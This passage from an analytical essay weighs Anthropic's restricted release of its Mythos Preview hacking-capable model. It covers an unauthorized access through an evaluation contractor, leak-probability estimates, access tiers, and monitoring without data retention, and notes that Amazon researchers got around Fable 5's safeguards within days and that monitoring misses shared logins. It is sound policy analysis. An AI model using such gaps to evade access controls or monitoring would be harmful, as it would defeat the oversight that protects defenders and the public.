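Monitoring would have missed an authorized evaluator who shared a login from the usual computer at the usual hours. It also produces false alarms, particularly about contractors whose job is to make strange requests, and it requires the company to keep records, which many business customers don't want. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that misuse can be spread over many sessions and accounts, so the company can't catch it by checking each request and then immediately deleting it. Anthropic therefore began keeping customers' data for 30 days with Fable 5, and companies in regulated industries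 objected.

### How likely is a leak?

Each of these controls becomes less reliable as more people gain access. David Lindner, the security chief who considered the leak inevitable, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that it became more likely with every addition to "this elite group".

Suppose each of N people independently has a 0.1% chance of letting an outsider in. The chance that none of them does is 0.999^N, so the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.999^N. The 0.1% figure is only an illustration, since nobody has measured the real rate.

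| People with access | Chance of at least one leak | Average number of leaks |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 2.5% | 0.025 |
| 50 | 5% | 0.05 |
| 3,000 | 95% | 3 |
| 50,000 | Almost 100% | 50 |

The result depends heavily on the rate. For the combined chance of a leak among 3,000 people to be only 5%, each person's chance would have to be about 1 in 58,000. Background checks and managed devices might reduce each person's chance a great deal, but probably not that much.

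Once the chance of at least one leak is close to 100%, the average number of leaks is a more useful measure. Increasing the number of people from 3,000 to 12,000 adds less than five percentage points to that chance, but it raises the average from three leaks to 12. With more leaks, an outsider who loses one route can look for another.

The most doubtful assumption is that each person's risk is independent, since people on the same platform are exposed to the same flaws. In an extreme case, there might be a 0.1% chance that the platform has a flaw that would cause every user to leak access, and no chance of a leak otherwise. Each person's risk would still be 0.1%, but the chance of any leak would also be 0.1%, whether the platform had 50 users or 50,000. The April access seems to fall between this case and full independence, because it took both a flaw in a platform and a few people willing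 to use it.

The formula also leaves out differences between people. A member of a Discord channel that hunts for unreleased models is much more likely to leak one than a typical bank engineer, and has more reason to look for a job with access. It leaves out how long each person has access, although someone with access for a year has more chances to leak than someone with access for a week. And it counts a leak to a friend who builds websites the same as a leak to a foreign spy.

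A realistic count has to cover everyone who can reach the model, including Anthropic's own employees, cloud staff, outside testers and vendors' workers. Lindner was thinking of staff at the Project Glasswing partners, but the April access came through an evaluation contractor.

### What research on staged release suggests

AI developers have been releasing models in stages since at least 2019. That year, OpenAI feared that people would use its language model GPT-2 to mass-produce misleading text, so it published four versions of increasing size over nine months and watched for misuse between releases. Two researchers from Brown University published their own version of the largest model about three months before OpenAI released the original. The delay gave people time to study the model, but OpenAI alone couldn't control how long it lasted.

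Toby Shevlane's *Structured Access* (2022) argues for keeping a model on the developer's servers and letting people use it remotely. The developer can then set rules for its use and change them later, which is impossible once people have a copy. Irene Solaiman's *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) describes six levels of access, from fully closed to fully open, and notes that tighter control reduces some risks but concentrates power in the developer. Both points apply to Mythos Preview. Anthropic was able to cut off the April access, but it had also decided largely by itself which companies would get help first.

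### Release designs since April

Anthropic first expanded the list, adding about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries on 2 June, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. It chose them based on how much damage an attack on their software could do. For most, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access, though the announcement doesn't list those requirements.

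The company also wrote that hundreds of thousands of organizations and individuals would probably need the most advanced hacking tools to defend themselves. Nobody could vet that many as closely as the first 50 partners, so wider access required a model that was safer with unvetted users.

A week later, Anthropic launched Fable 5 for the public beside Mythos 5 for approved users. When a request looks dangerous, Fable 5 passes it to a weaker model, so Anthropic can restrict the dangerous abilities and let everyone have the rest. This design would have suited the Discord group, since people who want to try a new model by building websites can pay for Fable 5. A contractor's key that gave access only to Fable 5 would also have been worth much less to a criminal.

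The weakness is that the safeguards have to work. In the 2 June announcement, Anthropic wrote that it had not yet built strong enough safeguards and that, as far as it knew, no other developer had either. It was apparently satisfied by 9 June, but Amazon's researchers got around some of the safeguards within days. Safeguards can also be too strict and block defenders whose requests look just like an attacker's.

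On 6 October Anthropic reorganized access for those defenders into three tiers.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work allowed | Defensive work, such as analyzing malware and checking reported flaws | Authorized attacks, including building exploits | Authorized attacks on critical systems, such as power grids |
| Who can apply | Organizations and individuals | Organizations | Organizations |
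| Users per organization | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Main security conditions | Multi-factor login; keys that expire within seven days | Phishing-resistant login, organization-controlled devices and background checks; API keys turned off | The same, plus single sign-on and malware protection |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, but reviews were taking longer | None; Anthropic reviews each case with the US government |

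Anthropic moved existing Glasswing members to Specialized Access. If the limit of 25 users applies to each member, the roughly 200 organizations that Constantin counted in June could have up to 5,000 users in total. At the illustrative rate of 0.1% per user, the chance of at least one leak would still be 99%. But these users need an approved device and a login that is hard to share, so the real rate should be lower than for contractors with ordinary keys.

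All three tiers include the later Mythos models. In April, only about 50 organizations could use Mythos Preview. Six months later, an independent researcher with a passport and a phone camera could apply to use its successors and expect an answer in two days. The researcher's tier, Defense Access, doesn't cover writing exploits, the ability that most worried Anthropic.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, at first criticized Anthropic's approach, calling the promotion of Mythos "fear-based marketing" in the week of Bloomberg's report, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez. But OpenAI already had its own vetting program, Trusted Access for Cyber. Blockport's *Anthropic, OpenAI Limit Access After Models Find Exploits* describes OpenAI's GPT-5.4-Cyber as refusing fewer security requests and able to examine compiled software without its source code. On 30 April OpenAI limited the model to verified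 defenders, according to AppSec Santa (2026).

OpenAI's design resembles the later split between Fable 5 and Mythos 5, because in both, vetted defenders get a less restrictive model than the public does. The vetting may be quick at either company. A security researcher who writes at AppSec Santa was blocked by Claude one morning and approved by Anthropic that afternoon. Quick approval is convenient for honest researchers, but a check that takes a few hours can establish who someone is much better than what they intend to do.

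Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which Anthropic announced on 1 September, provides monitoring for customers who want zero data retention. The customer stores the conversations in its own cloud account, encrypted with its own keys. Anthropic's automated systems, or the cloud provider's on some services, check a rolling window of these conversations for signs of misuse, including stolen credentials, and no Anthropic employee reads them.

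When the system finds something, it sends the customer's security team a report that contains no prompts or answers. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*, describes the public beta that opened in November. Anthropic doesn't charge for the service, but customers pay for the storage. They also need people to respond to alerts, and Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* warns that the alert queue is "now yours to staff".

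The system was a compromise after customers pushed back against the 30-day rule. OpenAI had announced a similar system a month earlier (Willing, 2026, *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*).

Anthropic built this for customers, and nothing suggests that it covers data-labeling vendors. If it did, it might have detected the contractors' key, but the alert would have gone to the vendor, which was responsible for the platform with the flaw. Anthropic would do better to receive alerts about evaluation contractors itself. Privacy would have been less of an obstacle on its feedback platforms, where it was already keeping the text of conversations.

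### Did defenders use the time?

On 2 June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within six to 12 months. The first downloadable model that came close, GLM-5.3, arrived in August, about four months after Mythos Preview launched.

The partners reported more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in the first weeks, according to Anthropic. Apart from Mozilla's repairs to Firefox, little is known about what they fixed in their own products, because companies often repair such flaws without announcing who or what found them.

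The open-source figures are public. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) quotes dashboard text saying that by 22 May Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to 281 projects and knew of 97 fixes, or 6% of the flaws reported. By 2 November the 629 fixes amounted to 12%.

Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck gives a much bleaker assessment in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (VulnCheck, 2026). He compares 37,966 findings with 217 marked as fixed, or about 0.6%, and calls it "a staggering failure". The news article *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) also reports his number of fixes.

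Both sets of numbers come from Anthropic, and they differ mostly in what they count. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, checked Garrity's figures against Anthropic's dashboard. The 217 are findings marked "fixed" in Anthropic's public list, while the 629 include every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, even if they never replied to Anthropic. The 37,966 are candidates, most of which no person had checked. The fairer ratio for judging how maintainers responded is 629 out of 5,087, because they can't be blamed for failing to fix flaws that nobody has told them about.

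Garrity's total is still useful for judging the whole program, because finding a flaw doesn't protect anyone while it waits in Anthropic's queue. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that people had reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidates and that this review was the bottleneck. Anthropic offered projects free scans, and some chose to receive reports that nobody had checked.

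This moves the bottleneck to the maintainers. Of 34 such reports that curl's maintainers have published, they rejected 19 as not being vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low severity and had yet to assess nine, according to VulnCheck. Since 26 October, curl has accepted reports of low- and medium-severity flaws only in public, because it was receiving so many from all sources. Anthropic reports much better accuracy, saying that 94.2% of the findings that outside security firms checked were valid. But Cornelißen points out that the firms had checked only about 17% of all findings, and that Anthropic counts as valid both duplicates and flaws that maintainers decline to fix.

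Both critics have an interest in promoting their own work. VulnCheck sells vulnerability data, and Cornelißen runs a smaller scanning project that reports that 80% of its 120 findings have been repaired. That result suggests that checking findings carefully before reporting them helps get them repaired, though this would be slow at Anthropic's scale.

Fixes were slow when they were especially needed, after GLM-5.3 came out. Garrity counted 202 findings marked as fixed on 8 September, soon after the release. Over the next two months that number rose by only 15, while Anthropic added nearly 12,000 findings. The number of duplicates rose from two to more than 1,600 in the same period, which may mean that other people were finding the same flaws, although some of the increase could reflect belated record-keeping.

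Anthropic calls the number of patches a lagging indicator because patches take a long time to create. That is true, and many users then take weeks or months to install them. These delays also mean that a four-month head start was too short for most of the flaws found during it.

### The case for restricting access anyway

The restriction helped defenders even though some people got around it. If Anthropic had released Mythos Preview to everyone on 7 April, attackers could have started searching for flaws on the same day as Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. Instead, the largest software companies had a few months to search first, and their customers benefited from the repairs without having access to the model.

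Garrity's own data offer some support for this. He found that attackers had exploited only two of 442 published vulnerabilities credited to Anthropic, and he takes that as a sign that the danger was exaggerated. But if maintainers repair a flaw before its details become public, attackers should rarely exploit it. We would expect a low number if the program were working or if most of the flaws were of little use to attackers, so the figure can't settle whether the danger was exaggerated.

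The time could also have helped with other preparations. Banks had started planning for faster repairs, and Anthropic had improved its safeguards before releasing a similar model to the public. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) reports that the company had repaired many weaknesses in its own systems by the end of November. An AI company that discovers a new danger in its model before launch usually has no other way to get such a delay.

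### The case against

Critics object, first, that a restriction gives false assurance. A bank may put off expensive repairs if it hears that only trusted organizations have the model. That would have been a mistake even in April, because outsiders had Mythos Preview from the first day. Brown advises companies to rehearse for an adversary who already has a tool that keeps finding unknown flaws, and the European Central Bank later gave banks much the same advice. Companies that follow it lose little if the restriction fails. But it is hard to tell everyone to hurry while also announcing that the danger is under control.

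The other main objection is that Anthropic favored large firms, since its launch partners included several of the richest companies in the world. Smaller companies may need the help more, and Lindner expects AI-assisted attacks to hurt them disproportionately.

There was also a dispute over what partners could tell others. In May, Representative Josh Gottheimer wrote to Anthropic that "no entity should be contractually restricted from warning others" about urgent risks. Quartz (2026) reports that Anthropic changed its policy on sharing findings amid pressure from him and others. The complaint was serious because the main defense of a short partner list is that everyone else benefits from what the partners find. A partner that keeps a flaw to itself, or repairs only its own copy of shared software, leaves the software's other users exposed.

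Anthropic has since done more for smaller defenders. It offers free scans to open-source projects, and its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* describes a fund with $35 million in credits for organizations that help maintainers secure their software. The October tiers also let individuals apply. But the stronger tiers still favor companies that can afford managed devices and background checks. A testing firm without a recognized accreditation or similar credential must show, among other things, that it has been registered for at least a year and employs at least two certified testers.

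The unfairness comes partly from better security, since much the same conditions that exclude a two-person company would have made the April access harder. Anthropic could reduce the unfairness by paying for devices and training, or by having a trusted outside firm run the model for small companies. The program already allows something similar, in which a security firm's staff use Claude on behalf of a customer, who receives only the finished work.

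On balance, I think Anthropic was right to restrict Mythos Preview, mainly because releasing it to everyone in April would have given attackers the same tool when almost none of the flaws had been fixed. But Anthropic used far more of the head start to find flaws than to get them fixed. Todd reports in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* that security experts had the same concern about the wider access in October. Anthropic plans to introduce a 30-day disclosure period for high- and critical-severity flaws in January 2027. That could push maintainers to fix flaws faster, but if they can't keep up, it could also give attackers the details of unfixed flaws.
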